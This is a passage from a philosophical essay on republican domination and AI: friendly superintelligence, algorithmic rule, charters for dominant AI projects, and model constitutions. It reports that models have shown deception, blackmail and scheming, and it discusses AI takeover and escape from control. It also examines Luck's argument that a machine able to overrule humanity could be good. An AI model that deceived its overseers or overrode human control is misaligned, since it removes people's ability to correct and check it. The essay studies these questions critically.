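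The two accounts clearly disagree about Kramer's gentle giant, a recluse. As Icardi explains, Kolodny thinks that the giant makes nobody inferior, though republicans generally count him as dominating his neighbours. Icardi prefers Dorothea Gädeke's account, on which a power to interfere counts as domination only if social structures support it. Torvald's power would count, because law and custom support it. A mugger's power would not count if he merely caught someone alone and passers-by would have stopped him. Kolodny replies that this is really an account of social hierarchy. If he is right, republicans who find it implausible that the giant dominates his neighbours can avoid that conclusion only by moving towards his view.

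Neither side fully explains why its complaint is so serious. Sharp argues that Kolodny bases claims to improvement on familiar interests, such as the interest in a flourishing life, but names no interest behind claims against inferiority. Kolodny traces our dislike of subordination to the pecking orders of other social animals, which may explain the feeling without justifying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination notes that theorists of domination also assume its injustice more often than they explain it.

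### Companies and machines

Kolodny holds that only natural individuals can be superior or inferior to one another, so ranking a person below a corporation would be "a kind of category mistake". People can still be inferior to the individuals who make decisions for a corporation or a state. He writes that the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people".

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes factories where algorithms have replaced human bosses. The algorithms assign work and can cut workers' paid hours or dismiss them, and the workers typically cannot contest these decisions. On Kolodny's account, the workers are not inferior to the algorithm, though they may be inferior to a director who can change its settings. Suppose the director dies and leaves the system running under a trust that nobody can alter. The workers' days would go on exactly as before, but there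 would no longer be anyone above them to whom they could be inferior.

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, welcome this feature of the view. They argue that governments could make people freer and more equal by letting automated systems apply the law in place of officials, who always have some discretion. Kolodny has written favourably of inherited laws, because nobody has a continuing relationship with the dead, and Sparks and Jayaram think the same reasoning applies to machines. They expect republicans to agree, since automated systems have no will to impose. But they accept that a bank's loan algorithm may just carry out the bankers' wishes, so they want citizens to be able to contest automated public decisions.

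In *Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule*, Müller (2023) objects that automation leaves the people who deploy the systems in power and only limits how they can use that power. Her objection seems right for any system that somebody can reprogram or switch off.

On Pettit's account, a dominating agent need not be human. He counts something as an agent if it can reliably achieve its goals as circumstances vary, guided by its representations of its surroundings. An agent need not make its own plans. Pettit's example is a team of lifeguards that follows ready-made plans but would dominate swimmers if it had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. A company easily counts as an agent. An AI system that devises plans as it goes along seems to count too, so it is doubtful that republicans should regard such systems as having no will. To dominate anyone, on Pettit's definition, the system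 would also have to know about its power. If the factory system met these conditions, it could dominate the workers even after the director's death.

A cap would therefore look different on each view. Kolodny is concerned with the power of the individuals behind an organization. Two companies that each stay under the cap would still be a problem if one woman controlled both, whereas a very large AI system might leave nobody inferior if every citizen had equal control over it. His account also covers some inequalities that Pettit's allows. Suppose good laws stop the founder of an AI company from interfering in Nora's basic liberties, but his systems let him decide which newspapers and research projects thrive. Nora may have little to fear from him, yet he has far more power over other people than she does. Reducing the founder's share would reduce that inequality, but tighter limits on what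 he can do with it might too.

Kolodny's account gives weaker grounds for objecting to a machine that has escaped everyone's control. He allows that being subject to an "alien power" may be objectionable even without a superior, and people could still complain if the machine harmed them. But he considers inferiority the more serious complaint, and nobody could make it about a machine.

Pettit can object to the machine's power directly, but his remedy may not work against it. Law can restrain Torvald because the state is stronger than he is. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that reforming institutions may not help when domination comes from the gap in ability between a superintelligence and the people overseeing it.

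### Complaint without blame

Even if Nora is dominated, it doesn't follow that Torvald wrongs her. A storm that destroys her house doesn't wrong her. But if a government that owes its citizens shelter then leaves her in the street, she has a complaint against it, even though it didn't cause the storm. If Torvald burns the house down, he wrongs her and is to blame.

Pettit thinks that complaints about domination can be like the complaint about shelter. They must be addressed to someone, but that may be a bystander who could put things right. His example is a new technology that makes people's hard-earned skills redundant. Perhaps nobody meant to harm them, but others could exploit their need by offering contracts that leave them open to domination. They can complain to a state that could support them but doesn't. Pettit warns against always looking for someone to blame, because it distracts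 people from understanding and rebuilding their institutions.

Nora's complaint is therefore against the legislators who could change marriage law. If they owe her equal protection and fail to provide it, they wrong her, though they may be blameless if they have never had reason to doubt the law. Showing that Nora has a complaint can be enough to show that she is wronged, even if no one is to blame, but it doesn't show that her husband is the one wronging her. Pettit's Torvald didn't make the law and can't repeal it, though he may owe it to her to do what he can, such as putting money in her name or campaigning for reform.

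The slave's kind master has no such excuse, because he could free the slave at any time. By keeping the slave, he withholds something he owes him, and his kindness in other ways doesn't make up for it. A benevolent actor with dominant AI-enabled power wrongs people in the same way if it refuses to give them control over that power when it could do so without unreasonable sacrifice, for instance by accepting a regulator's veto or handing over some of its computing capacity. Torvald can point to a stronger state that could fix the problem, but an actor stronger than everyone else can't, so the complaint falls on the actor itself.

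The actor might reply that if it gave up power, someone cruel would seize it. If that is true, keeping the power for now may not wrong anyone. But the reply excuses the actor only from remedies that carry this risk. Letting outsiders inspect its systems, or agreeing on a date and procedure for handing over control, might carry much less risk. So Pettit's notion of complaint is not enough to show that benevolent dominance always wrongs people. Whether it does also depends on what the actor could safely do about its position and whether it does it.

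Sparks and Jayaram give a reason to put more weight on blame than Pettit does. An official who decides someone's case is vulnerable to that person's anger and reproach, which gives the person some influence and may be part of relating as equals. In a caste system, those at the bottom are not supposed to criticize those at the top. People can criticize an automated system's decisions, but it makes little sense to resent the system. In a footnote, Sparks and Jayaram make an exception for highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, a case they considered remote in 2022.

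If a dominant machine can't respond to moral reasons, it can't wrong anyone, any more than a storm can. People could still complain to its developers while the developers could change it or switch it off. After that, nobody could put things right, and people could only complain about what developers and governments had failed to do earlier. Pettit's argument is therefore most useful before any actor becomes dominant, while a government can still act on the complaint.

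## A friendly superintelligence that could overrule everyone

Suppose someone builds a superintelligence that cares about people and treats them well, but that nobody could stop if it treated them badly. It would resemble a slave's kind master, except that its kindness might be far more dependable than any human's, and there would be no stronger state to free the people under it.

The Friendly AI problem is the task of building an AI that reliably cares about people. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues that solving it would still leave humanity enslaved. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that once computers had control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow objects to humanity having to depend on luck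 at all, whereas most people who worry about this have asked how to improve the odds.

### A pet with the run of the house

The philosopher Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, disagrees with Sparrow but sets out his argument in numbered steps. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us.
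4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow supports the third step by comparing us to pets. A dog may roam the house freely, but only for as long as its owner allows. The comparison is imperfect because owners routinely use their power, deciding when their pets eat, where they go and usually whether they breed. Some of our distaste at being a pet is probably a reaction to this constant interference, and a friendly superintelligence might not interfere like this.

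The argument therefore has to rest on Pettit's definition of domination as uncontrolled power to interfere in someone's choices. One objection is that a friendly AI's power would not be arbitrary, because it would interfere only to serve people's interests. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. In *Republicanism*, Pettit wrote that power is arbitrary unless something *forces* its holder to track people's interests as they judge them, and a ruler who does so out of kindness is not forced to.

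Perhaps the AI could ask people what they want and then carry it out, like a civil service working for a legislature. Sparrow finds this more promising, and accepts that people can often use AI as a tool for their own goals. But he holds that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A government must give its citizens reasons they can accept, and it is a hostage because citizens who remain unconvinced can stop it. Their ultimate check is the ability to overthrow the government, but they could not overthrow a superintelligence.

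No single citizen can overthrow a modern state either, so Sparrow must mean something that people can do together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Thomas Simpson's idea that protesters who take to the streets after an outrage can act as a team and check their government, even if they have no common plan or organisation. A superintelligence that could foresee and disperse every such protest would take this ability away, even if it left every law and election in place.

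*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* makes a similar point about central banks, whose independence is tolerable partly because legislators can change their mandates and sometimes do. A legal power to override a superintelligence would do little good if nobody could use it in practice. The "reason" half of Sparrow's phrase is also doubtful, because if the machine could talk people into almost anything, their agreement would no longer show that its reasons were good.

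Sparrow takes the assumption that the machine would have superior power from other writers, and calls it "an article of faith" among them. A brilliant system with no access to money, machinery or the internet can't overrule anyone, but there are reasons to expect a superintelligence with such access to acquire power. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, working at many times human speed. He thinks AI systems with these abilities would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to. They could use existing robots or pay people to act for them.

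Amodei then says the key question is how likely they are to choose it. Sparrow thinks this framing leaves out freedom, because it makes everything depend on the machines' motives. He suspects the framing is popular partly because many people think of freedom as mere non-interference, and partly because some of the organisations that fund the research already have great power over the public. These reasons might explain why people neglect his argument, but they aren't evidence that it is right.

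### Would not and could not

Some researchers hope for a machine that will never become unfriendly, because it starts out wanting to serve humanity and never wants to change its motives. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he still thinks the machine would dominate people, because it could "eat" them if it wanted to. For people to be free, the machine must be unable to harm them, not just unwilling, presumably because its design makes it impossible for it ever to want to.

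The distinction between a machine that cannot want to harm people and one that merely never will is less clear than it looks. A barrier such as a locked gate stops a master even when he wants to get in. No such barrier stops a machine that cannot want to harm people, so it is still true that it could harm them if it wanted to. By that test, it dominates them as much as the machine that merely never will want to. Sparrow could reply that an agent's abilities depend partly on what it is able to want, but then a human master with a strong enough conscience would not dominate anyone either.

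As with the gentle giant and the deterred criminal, it helps to ask who controls the restraint. If people can inspect the machine's motives, correct them and switch the machine off, its good behaviour depends partly on them. If nobody can change its motives, people are relying on something like a master's conscience, though a much steadier one. But if someone can change them, the problem of human masters returns, because a company that could rewrite the machine's motives at will would have its power for itself. To avoid both problems, people in general would need to share control over the machine's motives, and the machine would have to be unable to resist them.

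Sparrow sees three problems with fixed motives. He doubts that anything with hardwired limits on its desires would be an agent, and therefore that it would be "genuinely" intelligent. He also doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. Finally, he warns that the machine's fixed idea of people's interests could diverge from their real interests.

The doubt about agency is the weakest of these. Luck points out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this stops them being agents. He allows that Sparrow may have a much larger set of impossible desires in mind, but theologians have long considered a larger set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom* describes an influential conception of God as essentially good and rational, and this God is widely held to have free will. Pettit's own account of agency doesn't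 help Sparrow either, because a machine can reliably pursue its goals whether or not it could have had others.

The doubt may also undermine Sparrow's argument. Republicans like Pettit hold that only agents can dominate. If a machine with hardwired desires were not an agent, it couldn't be anyone's master, however powerful it was. People might still have a complaint against whoever chose its desires, but it would be about a human master.

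Sparrow makes a stronger case when he doubts that anyone could impose the limits. Amodei describes training an AI model as more like growing something than building it. He reports that models have shown deception, blackmail and scheming, and that they can behave differently in different circumstances, so testing may miss problems. Developers who can't reliably give a model a friendly disposition are far from being able to guarantee that it could never turn against people.

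The warning about drift would matter even if the engineering worked. Suppose legislators in Nora's Norway had built a machine in 1879 and fixed in it their sincere view of what was good for married women. It might still be protecting Torvald's authority today. The designers could tell the machine to serve people's changing interests, but it would then have to decide what those interests were. Its judgment would be final unless people could correct it, which would give them some control.

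### Would we want God to exist?

Luck's main reply is to replace the superintelligence with God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's minimal conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. On this conception God is also perfectly good, because being all-knowing he knows which action is best, and being perfectly free he has no irrational impulses to keep him from doing it. This God may never intervene in the world, but he could.

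Each part of Sparrow's case seems to apply to God. God's goodness doesn't give people control over him. He might listen to them before acting, but they could not remove him if they disagreed. They also could not pass the eyeball test, since they would have every reason to defer to him. Luck concludes that if Sparrow is right, we should hope that God doesn't exist. Anyone who hopes that he does must reject one of the premises.

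Some people accept the conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote, "I hope there is no God!" Kahane's *Should We Want God to Exist?* (2011) argues that such a view is coherent and differs from denying that God is good. Religious tradition also gives some support to the claim that God would be a master. The name Abdullah, for example, means "servant" or "slave" of God.

One can also accept only part of the conclusion. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiology of Theism* explains, someone can think that God's existence would be bad for her in some ways but good overall. She might dislike God knowing all her private thoughts, but think it worth accepting if he made sure that no suffering was pointless. She could likewise think that God's existence would make her less free but still be good overall.

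Sparrow's second premise is ambiguous. "We should not want anything to dominate us" may mean that we always have a reason against being dominated, or that we should reject it whatever else is at stake. The weaker claim is plausible, but it shows only that we have a reason not to want a friendly superintelligence. The stronger claim supports the conclusion that we should not want one, but few people who care about anything besides freedom would accept it. Luck's comparison with God is a good objection to the stronger claim but does not affect the weaker one. Sparrow seems to need only the weaker claim, since he allows that in some circumstances we should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets, though he insists that we see this as a threat and not a promise.

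Luck also asks whether we should want there to be no distant, advanced and extremely benevolent alien civilisation, merely because it could interfere with us if it chose. That does seem a strange thing to want. But a slave can want his master not to own him without wishing that the master had never been born. God's power is part of what he is, so wanting him not to have it means wanting him not to exist, but a superintelligence might exist without the means to overrule everyone. Sparrow's argument gives no reason to object to one that people could really control. The aim of a cap would be to achieve this by limiting what the machine, or whoever runs it, could do.

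### The decadent empire

Luck's positive argument compares two possible futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps people develop technologies that transform humanity. Despite the machine's efforts, people become decadent and fearful, and decide to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. In one future, the machine can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life. In the other, it can, and it prevents the attack.

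Luck thinks the future with the overruling machine is plainly better, even though the machine dominates humanity. He therefore revises Sparrow's first premise to say that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons. He calls this *optimal* rather than maximal freedom. The right kind of dominator would leave people as free as possible while keeping the power to interfere when that was right.

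The judgment about the two futures doesn't show that domination is harmless, though it is hard to resist. We can prefer the overruling machine and still regret that people live under it, as we can approve of a quarantine and regret that it confines people. Luck agrees that lost freedom matters. He thinks preventing harm has to be worth the loss of freedom, so it would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child a little too harshly but right to stop one from burning a child with a cigarette. He is less careful when he concludes that if a friendly superintelligence were bad, this would not be because it made people less free, as long as it was the right kind of agent. If the loss of freedom counts against the machine, it could be what makes the machine bad overall when its benefits are small.

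A republican may not even have to put another value ahead of freedom here. Presumably at least some of humanity's victims are persons too, and without the overruling machine they end up dead or dominated. Someone who wants as little domination as possible for everyone could therefore prefer the machine that stops the attack. Luck's example is most persuasive against people who care only about humanity's freedom.

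Luck's everyday examples also blur the difference between interference and domination. He suggests that people plotting an atrocity should arguably be dominated if uncontrolled interference is the only way to stop them. But the police can stop a terrorist or a violent parent while remaining answerable to courts and voters. Republicans don't object to that, though they would if the police were answerable to nobody. The decadent empire example seems to require an unanswerable power only because Luck has left out every other way of stopping the attack, such as a divided government, dissenting citizens or rival AI systems. It might be realistic to suppose that these would all fail, but the example gives no reason to expect it.

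The example also tells readers that the machine is right. People living under a real one would have to judge its reliability in advance, and a machine that could prevent an unjust war could also prevent a just one. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let q be the chance that the machine ever overrules humanity on something momentous, and p the chance that it is right when it does. Let B be the benefit if it is right, H the harm if it is wrong, and F the cost of living under its power even if it never acts. The overruling machine is worth having only if

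q[pB − (1 − p)H] > F.

Suppose that q is 10 per cent and that B and H are both 100. If living under the machine is not itself a harm, so that F is zero, the machine needs to be right more than half the time. If F is 5, it needs to be right more than 75 per cent of the time. If F is still 5 but H is 1,000 because a wrong decision would be permanent, it needs to be right more than 95 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, and many people would deny that freedom can be given a number in this way. But even on Luck's approach of weighing harms against benefits, the loss of freedom makes the machine harder to justify.

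### Parents and children

Luck finds support for optimal freedom in child-rearing. He cites the political philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* (2021) that children are better off under adults who have some dominating power over them. Gheaus uses an older, interest-based sense of "domination", in which adults dominate a child if they can set back the child's interests with impunity. She thinks defining it by the child's lack of control would make little sense, because young children don't yet have the authority to control how others raise them.

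Parents need some of this power for practical reasons. They make many decisions every day, often with no time to think, and will sometimes choose what suits them over what is best for the child. Officials could prevent this only by watching families constantly, which would destroy the intimacy that children need. Gheaus concludes that some domination is worth accepting for the child's sake. But she also calls it regrettable, so her argument supports the view that good results can outweigh domination, not that domination is harmless.

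The argument is harder to apply to adults. Luck concedes that children are vulnerable in ways adults aren't, and that benevolent domination may be permissible for children but not adults. He uses parents only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. He is right about that, but most of the features that justify parental power are missing in the case of a superintelligence.

Adults, unlike children, can already run their own lives, even if a machine could run them better. A patient can refuse treatment even if the doctor knows far more about the illness. Adults have this authority because they can make their own decisions, and they don't lose that ability when something cleverer arrives. Parental power is also supposed to shrink. Gheaus thinks children have a claim to the means of becoming independent and to more choice as they grow. Unless technology changes people a great deal, nobody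 will grow up to be the equal of a superintelligence, so its power would have no natural end.

Adults sometimes accept a degree of domination, as Gheaus notes, because loving someone means giving them the power to hurt you. This is probably the best parallel for Luck, since adults can judge for themselves. But adults can leave a relationship, even if leaving is painful, whereas humanity could not leave a superintelligence that controlled the world. Children born later would also never have agreed to it.

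In the post *Having slaves and raising children*, Gheaus points out that a kind slave-owner can free his slaves, while a parent who gave up custody to the state would hardly help the child. A friendly superintelligence would probably be closer to the slave-owner, because people managed their own lives, however badly, before it took control. If they had come to depend on it completely, withdrawing at once might be wrong, but the superintelligence could help them need it less.

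Gheaus's practical proposals also count against a single benevolent machine. She says republicans should not rely on parents being virtuous, and should object above all to their monopoly on care. Her remedies include compulsory early day care and a secular form of godparenting, so that every child has lasting relationships with several adults who can't shut one another out. If one adult failed a child, the child could then turn to another. The equivalent for AI would be several independent systems people could turn to for help, which is much closer to a cap than to Luck's lone dominator.

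### The AI parent

AI researchers have had a similar argument about the future economy. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei considers what might happen if AI became so cheap and capable that most people could no longer contribute economically. He thinks a universal basic income might be part of the answer, but suspects it would be only a small part. Another possibility is an economy of AI systems that would give people resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", based on judgment ultimately derived from human values. Amodei offers this as one of several ideas, all of which he says have "tons of possible problems".

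The computer scientist Boaz Barak answers this passage in his July 2026 essay *All Watched Over*. He acknowledges Amodei's uncertainty, but thinks that such systems would be like parents who look after their human children and decide how to reward or punish them. To him this looks "rather close to a benevolent dictator". Barak, who works on AI safety, expects AI to become far more intelligent than people, but denies that people must therefore accept a dictator of any kind.

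Whether he is right about Amodei's example depends on what people could fall back on. A machine that gave poetry prizes to people who were already secure would not dominate them, because they could do without the prizes. But if the same machine controlled their food and housing, they would have to live in ways it approved of. A basic income that citizens could claim by law, and that the machines could not withdraw, would therefore make Amodei's proposal much less like parental rule, even if the income were smaller than what the machines would have given out.

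In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries that people could be "puppeted" by AI systems that tell them what to do and say at every moment, giving them a good life without freedom or pride in what they achieve. We can object to this without a republican theory, because the machines would be interfering all the time. Amodei proposes making sure that AI models have people's long-term interests at heart, in a way that thoughtful people would endorse. This would probably prevent the puppeting, but it doesn't answer Sparrow's objection, because it improves the machines' motives without reducing their power.

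Barak wants to limit the power as well. He writes that no party, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. He thinks developers should train good behaviour into their models, but that a model's personality can't replace the democratic process. He credits America's success to checks and balances rather than to presidents who were saints or geniuses. He also recalls that real Soviet spies and terrorists were used to justify taking away people's freedoms, which he thinks in hindsight was not worth it.

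These arguments are partly about freedom and partly about welfare. The historical examples mostly support the welfare argument, because they suggest that people overestimate what they gain by giving up liberty for safety. They don't show that the same will be true of AI, where the dangers could be much greater. Barak says that people should be guided by evidence about both the risks and the safeguards. He also recognises that the trend in AI makes power harder to distribute. Computers became small and cheap enough for people to own, but the best AI systems keep getting larger and more expensive. He concludes that developers must build the distribution of power into AI from the start, because centralised means may never lead to a decentralised future. He doesn't say how large a share any one party could safely have.

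### Giving up the power

*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) proposes judging a superintelligence by how it treats weaker beings, by analogy with how people treat animals. A machine that passed this "Shepherd Test" would see what was wrong with domesticating humans and would not do it. If that only meant ruling them gently, people would still depend on the machine's conscience, and Sparrow's objection would stand.

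But a machine that cared about people's freedom would have a reason to give up its power to overrule them. It could refuse to control weapons, help people build independent systems, or make itself easier to switch off. It would also have to make these changes hard to reverse, because people would not be free if it could recover its power whenever it liked. Similarly, when a slave-owner frees his slaves, the law prevents him from taking them back.

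Sparrow and Luck agree that friendliness doesn't end domination, but they differ over whether people should ever welcome a dominator. Benevolence matters to that question because it affects how much good the machine would do and how much harm people would risk. It can therefore be part of a case for accepting a dominant machine, but it can't make the people under it free in the republican sense. Those who measure freedom by the probability of interference will disagree, but they would need a reason to be confident that the machine would leave people alone, and developers can't yet provide one.

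A cap that ruled out any power to overrule everyone would also rule out the machine that saves the galaxy in Luck's story. Supporters of the cap have to count that as a possible loss, but the loss is easier to accept while nobody can reliably tell such a machine from one that only appears benevolent, and while several weaker powers might be able to stop the attack together.

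## A dominant AI project bound by a constitution

A friendly superintelligence that nobody could overthrow would leave people relying on its goodwill. The people in charge of an AI project could try to avoid this by limiting their own power. Suppose a well-meaning project has become far stronger than everyone else, but it has a charter that limits what it may do, a court that hears complaints from anyone, and outside auditors who inspect its systems. Whether it still dominates people depends on what makes power arbitrary, and on what would happen if its leaders no longer wanted to obey these constraints.

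Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, describes how a project might reach such a position. Forethought defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the first project to build it might automate almost the whole economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up. It would then be, in effect, a world government. This would require very fast, sustained and concentrated progress, which Forethought considers possible but not certain.

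The note assumes that the project can align its AI, so somebody has to choose the principles the AI will follow. Forethought expects that, by default, the project's governing board would have the final say whenever the principles were unclear or someone wanted to change them. The project would hand power back, for instance by publishing its models, only if it chose to. So the project might well have a constitution from the start, but its own board could rewrite it.

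### Rules, interests and control

Suppose the project wants to build a data centre that would take most of a valley's water, and a town downstream objects. Republican theorists disagree about what would make the project's power over the town's water arbitrary.

Lovett (2012), in *What counts as arbitrary power?*, argues that whether power is arbitrary depends on procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains that, on this view, power is not arbitrary to the extent that it is reliably controlled by effective rules, procedures or goals known to everyone concerned. "Reliably" means that the constraints would still hold if circumstances changed a good deal.

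Lovett thinks even unfair rules can reduce domination. He imagines a dominant group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them, since the rules favour it anyway. In his view, the group then dominates the others less, though it may go on oppressing them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination, he was even willing to say that apartheid might have ceased to be domination if officials had strictly followed explicit rules. By the same reasoning, a published and strictly enforced rule that gave the project first claim on every river would make its power over the town less arbitrary. The townspeople could at least plan for a dry river, but most of them would probably still object to the project's power as well as to the loss of water.

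Pettit's 1997 account explains that objection better, because it requires that the powerful be forced to track the interests of the people they affect. In 2017, the philosophers Samuel Arnold and John Harris defended a version of it, which they consider Pettit's earliest and best view. They hold that power is not arbitrary if it tracks what is good for all of us as citizens. The rule about rivers fails this test because it serves the project.

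Now suppose an unelected panel of experts, whom nobody can remove, forces the project to use water in ways that are good for everyone. This seems to satisfy the interest account. Lovett objects that such accounts turn the worry about domination into a worry about the common good. People also disagree about what the common good is. People in the next valley may care more about the medical research done in the data centre than about the town's orchards, and the townspeople could then experience the panel's decision as somebody else's will.

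Pettit's later account requires that the people subject to a power control it. In one of his examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses to return it sooner, he interferes with her choice, but on her terms. Similarly, a state does not dominate its citizens if they share equally in controlling how it uses its power. The expert panel would fail this test unless people could direct or replace it.

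The control account allows for discretion. Congress lets the Federal Reserve set interest rates, and this need not reduce anyone's freedom as long as the bank answers for how it pursues publicly known goals. A single citizen among millions, however, has almost no control. Republican theorists can say that she has a *fair* share of it, but fairness is a moral notion, and Pettit wants "uncontrolled" to describe power without relying on a moral judgment.

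### Three charters

The accounts are easier to compare if we keep the project and its motives the same and change only what backs the charter. Suppose one clause forbids the project to take more than half of any community's water without that community's consent. A town complains under this clause, and the court rules in the town's favour.

Under a *self-amended* charter, the board can respond to the ruling by voting to change the clause. Under a *voluntary* charter, only a convention of outside delegates can change the clause. The project obeys this ruling, as it has obeyed every other, but neither the court nor anyone else could make it obey. Under an *enforced* charter, the court can tell other governments to switch off part of the project's computing capacity, and the project can't stop them.

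| Charter | Is power arbitrary if it must follow known rules? | If it must serve everyone's interests? | If the people under it must control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-amended | Yes, unless amendments are slow and public | Yes, since nothing forces the board to serve them | Yes |
| Voluntary | Largely, since the rules hold only while the project cooperates | Yes, if something has to force the project to serve them | Yes |
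| Enforced | No, even if the rules favour the project | No, if the rules serve everyone | No, if people share control of the rules and the enforcers |

The accounts mostly lead to the same conclusion about the self-amended charter. Lovett would presumably give it some credit if amendments took two years and the board had to announce them, because the town would have time to adapt. The accounts differ most on the enforced charter, because each has a different requirement for the rules that outsiders enforce.

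Well-meaning founders would probably find the voluntary charter most tempting, and in practice it may look just like the enforced charter for decades. Pettit's *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (2019) gives a historical parallel. In 1766 the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act after the American colonists complained. But it also passed the Declaratory Act, which claimed "full power and authority" to make laws binding them, making clear that it had repealed the tax by choice and not because the colonists could force it to.

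Pettit also imagines a state ruled by a committee that always decides on grounds that every citizen accepts as relevant. The citizens can't complain about how it reaches its decisions, but they can still complain about its power, because nobody forces it to decide this way. He thinks that even a virtuous ruler, whose goodwill doesn't depend on mood or ambition, can become corrupt or have a moment of weakness. He thinks an internal restraint would reduce domination only if it disabled the ruler, as a deep-seated neurosis might.

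This seems too strict if the question is how safe people are. Carter and Kramer would point out that a public charter makes abuse less likely, since a board that defied its own court might lose the trust of its staff and customers. But if the project needs those people, they are an external check, and the charter is not purely voluntary. With AI, the project may stop needing them. Kolodny might also be more lenient. As Pettit reads him, it is unclear whether a constitution must force officials to meet the conditions that keep them from being superiors, or whether officials can choose to meet them. If choosing is enough, a project that kept a voluntary charter might dominate everyone without making anyone inferior.

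An AI project could be far stronger than the rest of the world without dominating it, if outsiders can enforce its charter. It could have better scientists, weapons and forecasts than everyone else combined and still have one weak point that outsiders built in while they could and can use to stop it. Without a weak point, the project keeps its charter only by choice. Founders who could safely have accepted an enforced charter but chose a voluntary one have withheld control that they owed to other people, even if the project never breaks a rule.

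### Bad luck or ill will

Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" to decide how much control citizens need over their state. Every state makes decisions that some people hate, such as building a prison near their homes. If citizens control the state well enough, those who lose out have good reason to see the decision as bad luck, like a natural accident, rather than as a sign that a hostile will is in charge.

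In his 2026 colloquium paper, Pettit adds that a decision can pass the test even if hostility played a part in it, as long as the system, working properly, would have produced it anyway. Suppose a board member wants the data centre in the valley because the town's newspaper once attacked him. If impartial planners would have chosen the valley anyway for its cold river, the town has had bad luck, but otherwise it has a complaint against the people in power. The test concerns what the townspeople have good reason to think, so they may mistake bad luck for grounds for complaint, or the reverse.

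A state passes the test only if it cannot lock people inside its borders, single out individuals for worse treatment, or choose whatever laws it likes for everybody. Constitutional limits deal with the first two powers. The third calls for elections and ways to challenge the government in the courts, in the media and on the streets. A charter that the board wrote alone could prevent the project from singling out the town and still allow it to take half of every river on Earth. Lovett could accept such a charter if independent judges enforced it, but Pettit could not.

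The test may also be harder for an AI project to pass than for a state. Pettit thinks that nobody can complain about having to live under *some* state, because history has left the whole world divided into states and no one imposed that on anyone now alive. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI project, at least at first, because particular people decide to build it at a time when others could still prevent them. Someone who would accept losing a vote about a prison as tough luck doesn't have to see the project's existence the same way. Pettit's argument also oddly implies that this complaint might fade after a few generations, when the project had become part of history too.

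American policy in 2026 is a real example of power without public rules. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release, and said it did not require licensing. On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. The Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

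The government may have had good reasons, but without published criteria, Anthropic and its customers can't easily tell whether any other developer would have had to withdraw the same models. This kind of power is clearly objectionable on Lovett's account. It is somewhat less objectionable on Pettit's, because Congress, the courts and voters can still intervene, though it is hard to contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it.

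The episode also shows that a government can still stop a leading AI company. For that reason, Forethought thinks a private company is less likely than a government project to become a world government. If a government runs the project, pressure has to come from other countries, which could threaten war or withhold the equipment needed to make advanced chips.

### A constitution for the machine

AI developers also use the word "constitution" for a document that describes how a model should behave. Anthropic published one for its model Claude in January 2026. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks, and compares this to soldiers refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the October 2026 version, OpenAI asks its models to serve what people value, subject to human oversight and within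 firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

A model that refused an order to help with a coup would be a check independent of whoever gave the order. It might replace some of the protection that people lose when soldiers and officials are no longer needed. But at present each company writes the document that guides its models, and can itself revise that document and retrain the models. OpenAI, for example, has just reorganised its Model Spec.

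If no one could retrain the model, the public would instead depend on the model's judgment of which concentrations of power are illegitimate. Pettit considers a state run by a robot that has no will of its own and does everything citizens might wish. He argues that even if the robot kept up with people's changing interests, later generations would live under the will of whoever installed it, unless they could decide whether to keep it.

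### Judges who cannot follow the reasoning

An enforced charter also depends on somebody noticing when the project breaks it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, by Tony Rost, considers a superintelligence that a constitution confines to one area of government, such as monitoring treaties. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve its role, and they must regularly vote to renew it. Rost assumes that the system tries to do its job, but he still concludes that it would fail the test of non-domination, because people's right to override it might be useless in practice.

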